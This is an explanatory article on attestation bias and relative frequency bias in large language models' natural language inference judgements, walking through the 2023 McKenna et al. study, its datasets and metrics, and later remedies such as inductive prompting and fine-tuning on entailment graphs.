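# Attestation bias and relative frequency bias in language models' judgements of entailment

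## What entailment tests measure and how the 2023 study was built

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one statement in ordinary language follows from another. For example, "Google owns YouTube" follows from "Google bought YouTube", since owning is a consequence of buying. The reverse does not hold, even though both statements are true, because a company can come to own another in other ways.

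The premise is the statement a reader starts from, and the hypothesis is the statement that may or may not follow from it. The premise entails the hypothesis when anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. Directional entailment holds one way only, as from buying to owning, whereas "arrived at" and "got to" entail each other. NLI datasets often use three labels: entailment, contradiction (the hypothesis conflicts with the premise) and neutral (neither, as in the reversed Google pair).

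Large language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it, can do fairly well on such tests. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked how much of that performance depends on the premise, and reported two biases. Attestation bias is the tendency to affirm entailment because the model already calls the hypothesis true when asked about it alone. Relative frequency bias is the tendency to affirm entailment when the premise's predicate is rarer than the hypothesis's. A predicate is the phrase, such as "bought", that links the names in a statement. In tests where almost no premise supported its hypothesis, models answered "entails" 1.6 to 2.2 times as often under these conditions.

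### Why a true conclusion is not enough

The field uses an informal definition of entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini ran an early competition on the task for the European research network PASCAL. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they wrote that a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the text. *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), by Korman, Mack and colleagues, tests stricter definitions against counterexamples. For example, "Albany is the capital of New York" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" are both true, but people would not call the second a consequence of the first. The paper settles on a definition in which a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis from the premise.

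On this account, a reader can judge that a premise entails a hypothesis without believing either one. For example, "The moon is made of green cheese" entails "The moon is made of cheese", though both are false. A reasoner who consults the facts can therefore go wrong by approving a true hypothesis that the premise does not support, or by rejecting a false one that it does.

Some entailments depend on background knowledge. "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" only for someone who knows where Paris is, and Korman and colleagues count it as a proper entailment. Relying on knowledge is therefore sometimes legitimate, though in ordinary text it can be hard to tell when. McKenna and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by using pairs in which the two predicates determine the answer, and by leaving out datasets that test world knowledge.

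Practical systems depend on recognising entailment. To answer "What does Peugeot manufacture?" from a news archive, a program has to recognise that a report of a visit to Peugeot's car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. The PASCAL organisers gave this example and also pointed to summaries of several documents, where a sentence is redundant if the others already entail it. Systems must also get the direction of entailment right. Li, Hosseini and colleagues (2022) observed in *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* that someone who went to IKEA may not have shopped there, and a system that treats the two events as equivalent will give a wrong answer. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, still list question answering, summarisation and fact verification among the tasks that depend on this kind of inference.

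McKenna and colleagues worry about the case where a company puts its staff rulebook into the prompt and lets employees ask questions about it. A model that affirms whatever appeared in its training data could give employees a rule that the rulebook does not contain.

The 2023 study uses "hallucination" more narrowly than in everyday use, where the word covers any false or invented output. In the experiments, a hallucination is a false positive, meaning that the model answers "entails" when the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Such an answer counts as a hallucination even if the hypothesis is true. The study also offers the two biases as an explanation of hallucination in general use of language models, but this is an extrapolation because the experiments use multiple-choice questions and do not test free writing.

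### The hypothesis-only baseline

Doubts about NLI tests predate large language models. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on each of ten NLI datasets using only the hypotheses. Without the premises, a classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, but it did significantly better on six of the ten datasets. On SNLI, a large dataset built from photo captions, the classifier reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for guessing the most common label. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for systems given both statements (80.6%).

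Part of the explanation was how people had written the hypotheses. SNLI's crowd workers had to invent a contradiction for each caption, and an easy way to contradict a picture of somebody doing something is to say that the person is asleep. The words "sleeping" and "nobody" therefore indicated a contradiction even without the premise. The cause was different in the dataset with the 86.6% score, whose hypotheses included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can classify those without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treated this as a separate kind of bias because it reflects a regularity of the real world rather than how annotators wrote.

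In the 2023 study, McKenna and colleagues examined that second possibility without training any models. They gave each model the hypothesis by itself and asked whether it was true, false or unknown, after three short examples ("Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees" was the one for "unknown"). If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested. This measure is indirect because it records the model's answer, not whether the statement occurs in the training text, which outsiders could not search. Its advantage is that a model not trained on the dataset could not have learned the annotators' giveaway words from it. McKenna and colleagues speculate that attestation may also have helped the trained classifiers of 2018, but they did not test this.

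### Models, test pairs and prompts

The study covers three models. LLaMA-65B, from Meta, and PaLM-540B, from Google, had only gone through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003) had also been trained to follow instructions and to give answers that human raters prefer. The study includes both kinds of model because a fault common to all three probably comes from pretraining, the stage they share. GPT-4 appears only in a small appendix experiment because OpenAI disclosed too little about it.

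Most of the experiments use the directional part of the Levy/Holt dataset. Each statement has one predicate and two arguments, and the same two arguments appear in the premise and hypothesis. Levy and Dagan (2016) collected the original data for *Annotating Relation Inference in Context via Question Answering* by showing crowd workers a question and a list of sentences and asking which sentences answered it. They found that people, too, could rely on recall instead of inference. A worker asked whether "Eritrea invaded Ethiopia" answers "Which country borders Ethiopia?" may say yes because they know the two countries share a border, although an invasion does not imply a shared border (Italy also invaded Ethiopia). Levy and Dagan therefore replaced the answer with its type, so that workers read "[COUNTRY] invaded Ethiopia".

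The workers still had trouble judging the direction of entailment. In *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication*, Holt (2019) had experts recheck 150 pairs that the crowd had marked as entailing. The experts agreed with only 53%, and in 49 of the 150 the entailment ran the other way. Holt then had new workers judge both directions of every such pair, one after the other, which raised agreement with the experts to 95%.

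The directional test set drawn from this work has 1,784 pairs. Half (892) entail, and the other half are the same pairs reversed. A method that detects only that "buy" and "own" are related will give both versions the same score and do no better than chance. However, Li and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on the set and got 48.9% on a scale where chance is 0%, so the hypotheses contain clues to the answer that a system can learn if it trains on them.

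The second dataset, RTE-1, comes from the PASCAL competition and has 800 test pairs, again half of them entailing. Its sentences come largely from news text and vary much more than those in the first dataset, and its annotators could assume common background knowledge. It therefore separates inference from memory less precisely, and McKenna and colleagues used it mainly to test whether the effects carry over to ordinary NLI.

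The prompt joins the two statements in a simple frame such as "If Google bought Youtube, then Google owns Youtube" and offers three choices: A for entailment, B for neutral, C for contradiction. The researchers picked the frame that worked best for each model on separate development data. Before the question, every prompt gives four worked examples with short explanations. These use the Google pair and a pair about driving to the mall and going to the mall, each in both directions, so two of the four show that entailment can fail in reverse.

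The models needed examples in the prompt to perform well. On the development pairs, adding examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure explained below, on which guessing scores 50%) from 56.6% to 65.0% for LLaMA, from 61.5% to 80.2% for PaLM and from 64.5% to 74.6% for GPT-3.5. Similarly, *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that six models, whatever their size, needed at least one worked example to reach reasonable accuracy on five NLI benchmarks. The choice of examples also affects performance. Dikaios and colleagues tested five small models and found that the label on a single example significantly changed the performance of most of them. The 2023 prompt has two entailing and two neutral examples, which at least avoids an obvious lean towards "entails".

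### Four alterations of the data

To find out what a model's answer depends on, McKenna and colleagues changed one part of each pair and kept the rest.

The random-premise test replaces the premise's predicate with an unrelated one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the altered premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. The hypothesis is unchanged, so it is exactly as familiar as before, but the test now labels every pair "does not entail". When the researchers checked the altered pairs by hand, 86.6% were non-entailing, 3.8% were undecidable and 9.6% happened to be real entailments. A perfect reader would therefore be marked wrong on roughly one pair in ten, so the error rates on this test are better for comparing conditions than as absolute figures.

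The other three alterations replace the names but keep the predicates, so the correct label stays the same. In the original pair, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice".

- Type placeholders: "location X exports tons of food Y" entails "location X exports food Y".
- Random rare entities, from the least common 5% in a large news collection: "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies" entails "Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies".
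- Random common entities, from the most common 5%: "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith".

Replacements always match the type of the original, because a predicate's sense can change with its arguments, as "run" does between running a company and running a piece of software. The placeholders do for the models roughly what Levy and Dagan did for their human annotators. A model that works from the predicates should give the same answer to all four versions of the India pair, while one that recalls facts about India and rice loses its cue when those names are replaced.

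### From answer letters to scores

For the random-premise test the researchers simply counted letters, with A as "entails" and both B and C as "does not entail". Comparing overall performance takes more, since a model may be sure of one answer and nearly undecided on another. They therefore combined the letter with p, the probability the model gave to it:

- if the answer is A, entailment score = 0.5 + 0.5 × p
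- if the answer is B or C, entailment score = 0.5 − 0.5 × p

An answer of A with probability 0.8 gives a score of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and an answer of B with the same probability gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. These scores rank the pairs from the most confident "entails" to the most confident rejection, and the next step uses only this ranking. The scores are not true probabilities of entailment, because they leave out how the model divided the remaining 0.2.

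A precision-recall curve shows how well a model's scores separate pairs that entail from pairs that don't. For a given threshold, every pair that scores above it is treated as entailing. Precision is the share of those pairs that really entail, and recall is the share of all real entailments that score above the threshold. Varying the threshold produces the curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarizes the separation as a single number.

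Plain AUC has a drawback when the datasets differ in make-up. Random guessing has a precision equal to the share of entailing pairs, so a set with many of them flatters every method. Li and colleagues corrected for this by measuring only the gain over chance. With ξ for the precision of random guessing, their formula is

normalised AUC = (AUC − ξ) / (1 − ξ)

Random guessing now scores 0% and perfect sorting scores 100%. On the development pairs, where ξ is 50%, LLaMA's 65.0% becomes (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 30%.

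### Consistent and adversarial subsets

A bias can produce right answers. A model that affirms everything it remembers as true will be correct about "Google bought YouTube, so Google owns YouTube" without having used the premise, and an average over the whole test set hides this. McKenna and colleagues therefore divided the test pairs by whether the bias would lead to the correct label. On the consistent subset it would, and on the adversarial subset it would give the wrong one. For attestation bias the cases look like this:

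| Premise | Hypothesis | Is the hypothesis attested? | Correct answer | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | Yes | Entails | Consistent |
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | Yes | Does not entail | Adversarial |
| Apple owns Samsung | Apple bought Samsung | No | Does not entail | Consistent |
| Apple bought Samsung | Apple owns Samsung | No | Entails | Adversarial |

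A model that answered purely from memory would get every consistent pair right and every adversarial pair wrong. A model that answered from the premise should score about the same on both subsets if they are otherwise equally hard.

Each model's own answers determine which hypotheses count as attested, so the split between consistent and adversarial pairs differs slightly by model. Levy/Holt has 955 consistent and 829 adversarial pairs for LLaMA, 947 and 837 for GPT-3.5, and 999 and 785 for PaLM. Predicting entailment whenever the hypothesis is attested would therefore be correct for only 53% to 56% of the full set. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reused the method on the same 1,784 pairs and reported a split of 956 to 828.

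The split for relative frequency bias is the same for every model because it uses word counts from Google's digitised books, not model outputs. The researchers excluded the third of the pairs whose predicates were about equally common. Of the remaining Levy/Holt pairs, 972 were consistent and 220 adversarial, so a rule based only on which predicate was rarer would be right about 82% of the time. The RTE-1 counts were much closer, at 286 and 247.

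## Attestation bias and attempts to reduce it

Attestation bias concerns hypotheses that a model calls true when asked about them alone. McKenna and colleagues treat such an answer as a sign that the training text supports the hypothesis, but the model may instead have inferred it from other text or guessed that it sounds right. Models clearly do guess sometimes. When the researchers replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", leaving no particular fact to recall, LLaMA still called 111 of the 1,784 hypotheses true, while GPT-3.5 called only 2 true.

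### False "entails" answers on random premises

On the unaltered Levy/Holt pairs, GPT-3.5 answered "entails" for 77.6% of attested hypotheses and 63.6% of the others. The difference was larger for LLaMA (63.6% and 37.1%) and PaLM (67.9% and 41.2%). The attested hypotheses may have had supporting premises more often, so these figures alone do not show a bias. The random-premise test rules out that explanation, because nearly every "entails" answer on it is wrong.

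| Model | False "entails", hypothesis attested | False "entails", hypothesis not attested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 39.7% | 20.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.3% | 18.8% | 2.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 39.9% | 19.9% | 2.0 |

About one in ten random premises entail their hypothesis by accident, but this probably does not explain the difference. If these cases were spread evenly and GPT-3.5 affirmed all of them, removing them would leave error rates of about 35% and 10%, a larger ratio than before. They would exaggerate the bias only if they were more common among attested hypotheses, which is possible because very general statements are both easy to believe and easy to entail.

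The wording of this test's prompt, "If [premise], then [hypothesis]", raises another doubt. In elementary logic, a sentence of that form (a "material conditional") is true whenever its second half is true, so a model that read the prompt this way could correctly affirm every attested hypothesis. However, there are other accounts of conditionals, and *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a study of one-step logical inferences, draws on more realistic ones from philosophy, linguistics and logic. The prompt's worked examples also count against the elementary reading. "If Google owns Youtube, then Google bought Youtube" has a true second half, but the answer given is "Neutral".

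Ordinary speakers expect the first half of a conditional to be relevant to the second. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) illustrates this with "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". The TV may well be working, but the sentence is still unacceptable because the socks have nothing to do with the TV. Many random-premise items have the same fault, since their premises are unrelated to their hypotheses.

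### Names as a cue to memory

The random-premise test compares different hypotheses, so attested hypotheses could differ from the rest in some way besides being attested. Swapping names avoids this problem because it removes the familiar fact but leaves the predicates and correct answers unchanged. The table shows recall, the percentage of real entailments that each model affirmed.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Rare names | Common names |
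|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4 | 66.9 | 63.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 52.4 |

Precision stayed about the same or rose slightly in most conditions. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names act as "indices" to memory, so that a familiar pair of names leads the model to retrieve a stored statement and use it to answer the question. They also note that recall was lower with common names than with rare ones in all three models, and infer that the more often something appears in a model's training data, the worse the model is at drawing new inferences about it.

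Memory of the hypothesis cannot explain that last difference, because neither kind of swap is likely to produce a statement from the training text. The models may instead have rejected some statements because they were implausible. "Helsinki exports Granny Smith" conflicts with common knowledge about Helsinki and apples, whereas a model may have learned too little about Sloterdijk to treat its exporting oatmeal cookies as implausible. A model that rejects the Helsinki pair for this reason still lets background knowledge override the premise, but it does so by judging plausibility instead of retrieving a fact. Unnatural wording may also contribute, since PaLM had lower recall with placeholders than with either set of real names.

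The fall in recall also overstates how much worse the models became. Much of the change in GPT-3.5's results came from its answering "entails" less often. Its precision and recall imply that it gave that answer for about 74% of all pairs with the original names and about 40% with common names. It correctly identified fewer entailments but also made fewer false positives, so its accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. It did get worse at ranking the pairs, though. On the development data, its normalised AUC (on which guessing scores 0%) fell from 49.2% to 34.2% when common names replaced the originals, and PaLM's fell from 60.9% to 35.3%.

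LLaMA fits the account least well. Its recall fell by only 1.5 points with placeholders, and on RTE-1, the dataset of more varied news sentences, it rose from 52.5% to 57.3% with placeholders and to 60.5% with rare names. McKenna and colleagues attribute this to noise, suggesting that RTE-1 was too hard for the weakest of their three models. GPT-3.5 behaved as expected on RTE-1, dropping from 96.5% to 91.3% with placeholders and to 80.5% with common names. PaLM's recall fell by 12.5 points with placeholders but by only about 2 with real names.

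Combining the two alterations gives better evidence that names matter. With random premises, the three models falsely answered "entails" 31.3% of the time on average when the original names were kept and 16.6% when placeholders replaced them. A general reluctance to say "entails" could also explain part of that drop, but here any such reluctance made the answers more accurate.

### The cost on adversarial pairs

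The researchers measured how much attestation affects performance by comparing normalised AUC scores on pairs where attestation points to the right answer (consistent) with scores on pairs where it points to the wrong one (adversarial).

| Model | Names | Consistent | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Original | 65.5 | 8.1 | 57.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | Placeholders | 52.1 | 34.4 | 17.7 |
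| GPT-3.5 | Original | 85.0 | 10.8 | 74.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Placeholders | 67.1 | 18.8 | 48.3 |
| PaLM-540B | Original | 79.1 | 31.5 | 47.6 |
| PaLM-540B | Placeholders | 58.1 | 46.6 | 11.5 |

With the original names, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 were good at the consistent pairs and only slightly better than chance at the adversarial ones. Replacing the names with placeholders reduced the gap between the two sets for every model, although part of the reduction came from lower scores on the consistent pairs. For GPT-3.5, the adversarial score rose by 8 points while the consistent score fell by 18.

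Recalled facts are unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's remaining gap of 48.3 points, since it called only two of the placeholder hypotheses true. The pairs were still sorted into subsets by its answers about the original hypotheses, so some other feature of those hypotheses, such as the choice of predicate, may have led to correct answers on one subset and wrong ones on the other.

McKenna and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection, that a model's answers about truth might reflect its own quirks, such as a reaction to certain words or sentence patterns. They sorted the pairs again, counting a hypothesis as attested if a majority of the three models judged it so. The gap grew slightly for LLaMA (to 58.8 points) and PaLM (to 52.4), but for GPT-3.5 it shrank from 74.2 to 47.3. They conclude that noise in the measure has only a marginal effect. That is fair for LLaMA and PaLM, but GPT-3.5's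 gap shrank by more than a third. The vote also cannot rule out a quirk that all three models share.

They ran a smaller check on GPT-4, using the majority vote in place of GPT-4's own answers about truth and giving it no worked examples. OpenAI did not supply the probabilities needed for AUC, so they reported F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 85.1 on consistent pairs and 67.6 on adversarial ones. Always answering "entails" would have scored 70.3 and 62.0, so GPT-4 beat that baseline by 14.8 points on consistent pairs and 5.6 on adversarial ones. This suggests GPT-4 had the same weakness, but the check did not include random premises or changed names.

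The source of the bias is only partly clear. LLaMA and PaLM showed it after pretraining alone, so a model can acquire it without instruction tuning or human feedback. McKenna and colleagues attribute it to statements memorised from the pretraining text. However, their experiments do not trace any answer to a particular passage, and a model that had learned which statements are plausible, without memorising them, could produce many of the same results.

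### Telling the model to ignore truth

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. McKenna and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, the only instruction-tuned model of the three. They told it that the statements were hypothetical and that it should ignore their "veracity".

The instruction had little effect. On the random-premise test, false "entails" answers fell from 41.3% to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the others. The ratio between them stayed at 2.2, so the model answered "entails" slightly less often but relied on attestation as much as before. Changing the names still lowered recall. With the instruction, the drop shrank from 37.0 to 32.7 points for common names but grew from 16.6 to 21.5 points for placeholders.

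### Using the bias to test the inference

Tianyang Liu and colleagues took a different approach in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*. They left the bias in place and rewrote the questions so that answering from belief would more often give the right result. The method has four steps:

1. The model identifies the type of each name in the premise, such as "company".
2. It writes about ten new premises with the same predicate and other names of the same types, choosing names that make each premise true as far as it knows.
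3. The new names replace the old ones in the hypothesis, which gives about ten new pairs.
4. The model judges each new pair, and the average of its scores becomes the answer to the original question.

Suppose the question is whether "Google owns YouTube" entails "Google bought YouTube". Both statements are true, so a biased model tends to answer yes. One of the new premises might be "Google owns Gmail", with the hypothesis "Google bought Gmail". Google built Gmail itself, so a model that relies on memorised facts will reject this pair, which lowers the average. In the reverse direction, "Microsoft bought LinkedIn" gives the true hypothesis "Microsoft owns LinkedIn", and other real purchases will usually give true hypotheses too. The model in effect checks a general rule against known cases, which is why the method's name refers to induction.

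For Llama-3-70B, a later Meta model, the score on adversarial pairs rose from 0.01 to 23.83. The score on consistent pairs fell from 81.08 to 69.59, because the model can no longer guess the answer as easily from the original hypothesis. The gap between the two groups fell from 81 points to 46. The method also takes more compute, since the model has to write the new premises and then answer about ten questions instead of one.

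Checking known cases can detect a failed inference only if a counterexample is among the cases the model has learned and the model happens to select it. Every president of the United States so far has been a man, so whenever the premise "X was president of the United States" is true, the hypothesis "X was a man" is also true. The average would therefore favour entailment, although being president does not entail being a man.

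### Fine-tuning on false but valid examples

In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning the model itself, which means training it further on a specialised set of examples. Li, Cheng and their co-author Mark Steedman also worked on the 2023 study and on the method of rewriting premises, so the evidence for both remedies comes from largely the same group that reported the bias.

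The training examples come from an entailment graph, a network of predicates in which an arrow from one to another means that the first entails the second. A program extracts the predicates and entailments by parsing a large collection of text, so no one has to label pairs by hand. Cheng and colleagues turn these relations into statements that are counterfactual but logically consistent. For example, an arrow from "bought" to "owns" could yield "Apple bought Samsung" and "Apple owns Samsung". Both statements are false, but the first entails the second. A model cannot learn to label such a pair correctly by checking whether the hypothesis is true, so the training rewards it for using the relation between the predicates.

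To measure the result, they built random-premise versions of existing NLI datasets and calculated an AttBias score, which is the difference between two rates of false "entails" answers:

AttBias = rate for attested hypotheses − rate for hypotheses that are not attested

A score of 0 means that attestation makes no difference to how often the model wrongly affirms entailment. A model can score 0 and still make errors, for example by affirming entailment for half of the random premises in both groups.

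The models they tested included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that the company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They compared fine-tuning with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The AUC figures below are for the ordinary Levy/Holt pairs and are not normalised.

| Treatment | AttBias (lower is better) | AUC on Levy/Holt (higher is better) |
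|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 69.25 |
| Chain-of-thought prompts | 15.1 | 65.65 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.6 | 71.49 |

Chain-of-thought prompts reduced the bias considerably, but they also made the model worse at separating entailing pairs from the rest. Fine-tuning reduced the bias by about 70% and improved the AUC by about 2 points. The improvement may be small because the bias barely lowers average performance on ordinary Levy/Holt pairs. In the 2023 study, attestation predicted the right answer slightly more than half the time, so a model that stops relying on it loses some correct answers as well as wrong ones. Performance also improved when Cheng and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on datasets in which random names replaced the originals, where recalled facts should give little help.

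## Relative frequency bias and what strengthens it

Relative frequency bias depends only on the predicates, not on names or facts. A model that followed it completely would answer "entails" whenever the premise's predicate is rarer in text than the hypothesis's, and "does not entail" whenever it is more common. A model can therefore apply this rule even when it has nothing to recall.

McKenna and colleagues illustrate the rule with a pair of sentences about whiskey, for which it gives the right answer in both directions without using the meaning of either predicate. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and the rule gives this answer because "consists chiefly of" is rarer than "contains". In the reverse direction, the premise has the more common predicate, so the rule gives "does not entail". This is correct because a drink can contain alcohol without being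 mostly alcohol.

### Word frequency and generality

The rule often works because specific words often entail more general ones and tend to be rarer. Sprinting entails running, for example, and people write about running more often. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, measured this difference in frequency for verbs using WordNet, a database that connects words to more general and more specific ones. On their scale, the specific verbs (such as "whisper") had an average frequency of 4.13 and the general ones (such as "talk") 12.18.

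The link between a word's rarity and its specificity has exceptions. In *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2022) borrow from psychology the idea of a "basic level" of everyday words, such as "dog" and "table". Words become rarer as they get either more general or more specific than this level. People say "cat" more often than "mammal", so applying the frequency rule would lead to the wrong conclusion that being a cat does not entail being a mammal. However, far more rare words are specific than general.

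Some entailments do not involve a more general word. "The laptop satisfied the criteria" entails "The laptop was assessed against the criteria" because the assessment had to come first. That relation does not make the second phrase more common than the first.

The 2022 paper also found signs of the link inside a language model, RoBERTa. When a predicate was missing from an entailment graph, the researchers replaced it with its nearest neighbours among RoBERTa's numerical representations of phrases. They expected these neighbours to be more common and hence more general. Replacing predicates in the premise raised the share of Levy/Holt entailments that the graph could find by 16.3 points, with slightly better average precision. Replacing them in the hypothesis lowered average precision from 60.2% to 58.0%.

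More general substitutes would have these effects. The premise can safely become more general, because if "obliterated" entails "beat" and "beat" entails "played", then "obliterated" entails "played". A hypothesis cannot, because a premise that entails "played" may not entail "obliterated".

### How often the rule is right

To apply the rule, McKenna and colleagues averaged Google N-grams book counts from 1950 to 2019. They removed the names and reduced verbs to their dictionary form, so that "bought" and "buys" both count as "buy". They left out pairs with similar counts because books are only a rough guide to a model's training data.

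The rule is right for 82% of the remaining Levy/Holt pairs but does little better than guessing on those in RTE-1 (54%), where the answer often depends on more than one predicate. A model with this bias would therefore look much more competent on Levy/Holt than on ordinary text.

The same pattern may explain part of the hypothesis-only classifier's success on Levy/Holt, since a common, general predicate in the hypothesis already makes entailment more likely. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* introduced a question-answering test designed to limit such clues. Its false statements were made by replacing a predicate with a more specific one, such as changing "John goes to IKEA" to "John drives to IKEA", and were chosen to be about as frequent as the true ones. A classifier that saw no context scored 51.0% on the English version (guessing scores 0%), compared with 78.3%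 on a similar earlier test. Matching the frequencies was only one of several changes, and other clues clearly remained.

### The effect on the models' answers

McKenna and colleagues tested whether models follow the rule even when it is useless by replacing the names in the random-premise test with placeholders. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM still answered "entails" 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as often, respectively, when the premise's predicate was rarer than the hypothesis's.

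An earlier draft of the paper, with ratios of 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0, gives the underlying rates of false "entails" answers, as well as the rates for random premises with the original names.

| Model | Names | Premise rarer | Premise more common | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Placeholders | 26.9% | 18.0% | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Placeholders | 23.8% | 14.0% | 9.8 |
| PaLM-540B | Placeholders | 11.5% | 5.8% | 5.7 |
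| LLaMA-65B | Original | 32.2% | 28.4% | 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 40.8% | 29.6% | 11.2 |
| PaLM-540B | Original | 31.4% | 24.9% | 6.5 |

The researchers concluded that frequency matters less when a model can use its memory of the names. The ratios fit this conclusion, since they are only 1.1, 1.4 and 1.3 with the original names, but the differences in percentage points fit it only for LLaMA. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM, using placeholders removed many false answers but left the gap between the two groups about the same or slightly smaller.

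The scores on ordinary Levy/Holt pairs are better evidence that replacing names with placeholders strengthens relative frequency bias. With the original names, normalised AUC was on average 10.1 points lower on pairs that contradict the frequency rule than on pairs consistent with it. With placeholders, it was 16.1 points lower. Placeholders also reduced the average gap for attestation from about 60 points to 26. Blocking memory therefore exposed the models' use of relative frequency, though this affected scores less than attestation did.

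McKenna and colleagues suggest that the frequency gap is smaller because a rule about pairs of predicates may be harder for a model to learn, and because the book counts are crude. The adversarial set is also small, with 220 items made from 110 pairs of predicates in context, each used in both directions.

In their check of GPT-4, the model also did worse on adversarial pairs, with an F1 score of 69.7 compared with 74.6 on consistent pairs. Always answering "entails" would score 66.7 on either set. With so few adversarial items, the difference between GPT-4's two scores could be due to chance.

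### Could the models be tracking generality instead?

A model that understood the predicates would also appear to follow the frequency rule on ordinary pairs. It would accept that sprinting entails running and reject the reverse, and its answers would match the word counts because general verbs are more common. A perfect model would also get the adversarial pairs right, but an imperfect one might score lower on them without using frequency, if it handled entailments from specific to general better than other kinds.

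Random premises remove much of this problem, since an unrelated premise should not entail even a general hypothesis. But 9.6% of the random premises did entail their hypotheses by accident, and this probably happened more often when the hypothesis was general. For example, "person X went to location Y" follows from X visiting, touring or moving to Y, while few premises entail "person X emigrated to location Y".

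The hand check gives only an overall rate of accidental entailments, but a rough calculation shows how much an uneven split could matter. Suppose the rate was 14% when the hypothesis had the more common predicate and 5% when it had the rarer one, which averages to about the observed figure. If the models recognised these entailments as often as they recognised real ones with placeholders (51% to 76% of the time), correct answers would make up about half of LLaMA's difference in the placeholder test and three-quarters of PaLM's. A more even split would explain less. The test supports a frequency bias but may considerably overstate its size.

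General statements may also seem more plausible on their own, because they claim less. A model that favoured plausible hypotheses would answer "entails" more often for them without comparing the two predicates. A better test would use hypotheses that are more general than their premises but also rarer, just as "mammal" is more general than "cat" but less common. A model should do badly on these pairs if it relies on frequency, but well if it can identify the more general predicate.

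### Remedies that widen the gap

Cheng and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning teaches models to use frequency. They first measured the average frequency of verbs in four datasets, using a library that combines counts from several kinds of text. The datasets included MNLI, a large dataset that pairs premises from varied sources with hypotheses written by people, and the set of false but valid examples made from entailment graphs.

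| Dataset | Entailing: premise | Entailing: hypothesis | Not entailing: premise | Not entailing: hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graphs | 36.05 | 209.10 | 109.35 | 32.84 |
| Levy/Holt | 9.97 | 24.29 | 8.38 | 6.53 |
| RTE | 60.89 | 62.24 | 73.01 | 60.09 |
| MNLI | 69.30 | 72.71 | 69.10 | 65.80 |

In all four datasets, the verbs in the hypothesis are more common than those in the premise when the premise entails the hypothesis, and less common when it does not. For entailing pairs, the difference is 5% or less in RTE and MNLI, but in the entailment-graph data the hypothesis verbs are nearly six times as frequent as the premise verbs. Training on these examples therefore encourages a model to use verb frequency to predict entailment.

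The researchers then fine-tuned four models on the entailment-graph data and tested them on Levy/Holt. The AUC figures here are not normalised.

| Model | Consistent, before | Consistent, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

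The gap between scores on the consistent and adversarial sets widened for every model, growing from 12.3 to 22.7 points for LLaMA-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning increased the models' reliance on frequency and reduced their ability to reason in the opposite direction. However, most of the widening comes from improvement on the easier, consistent items, where scores rose by about 9 points, while adversarial scores fell by an average of only 0.3 points.

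Greater reliance on frequency could still be part of the explanation. That reliance would lower the adversarial scores, but training may also have taught the models real entailments that offset the drop. Alternatively, the models may have learned many entailments from specific to general and few of other kinds, without using frequency as a shortcut. The AUC scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

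The researchers' error analysis does not settle the question either. Before fine-tuning, the entailments that the models missed had verbs in the hypothesis that were, on average, more common than those in the premise. After fine-tuning, the premise verbs were the more common ones in the missed entailments, for all four models. Reliance on frequency would produce that change, but so would learning the specific-to-general cases, because most of the remaining errors would then be on other cases.

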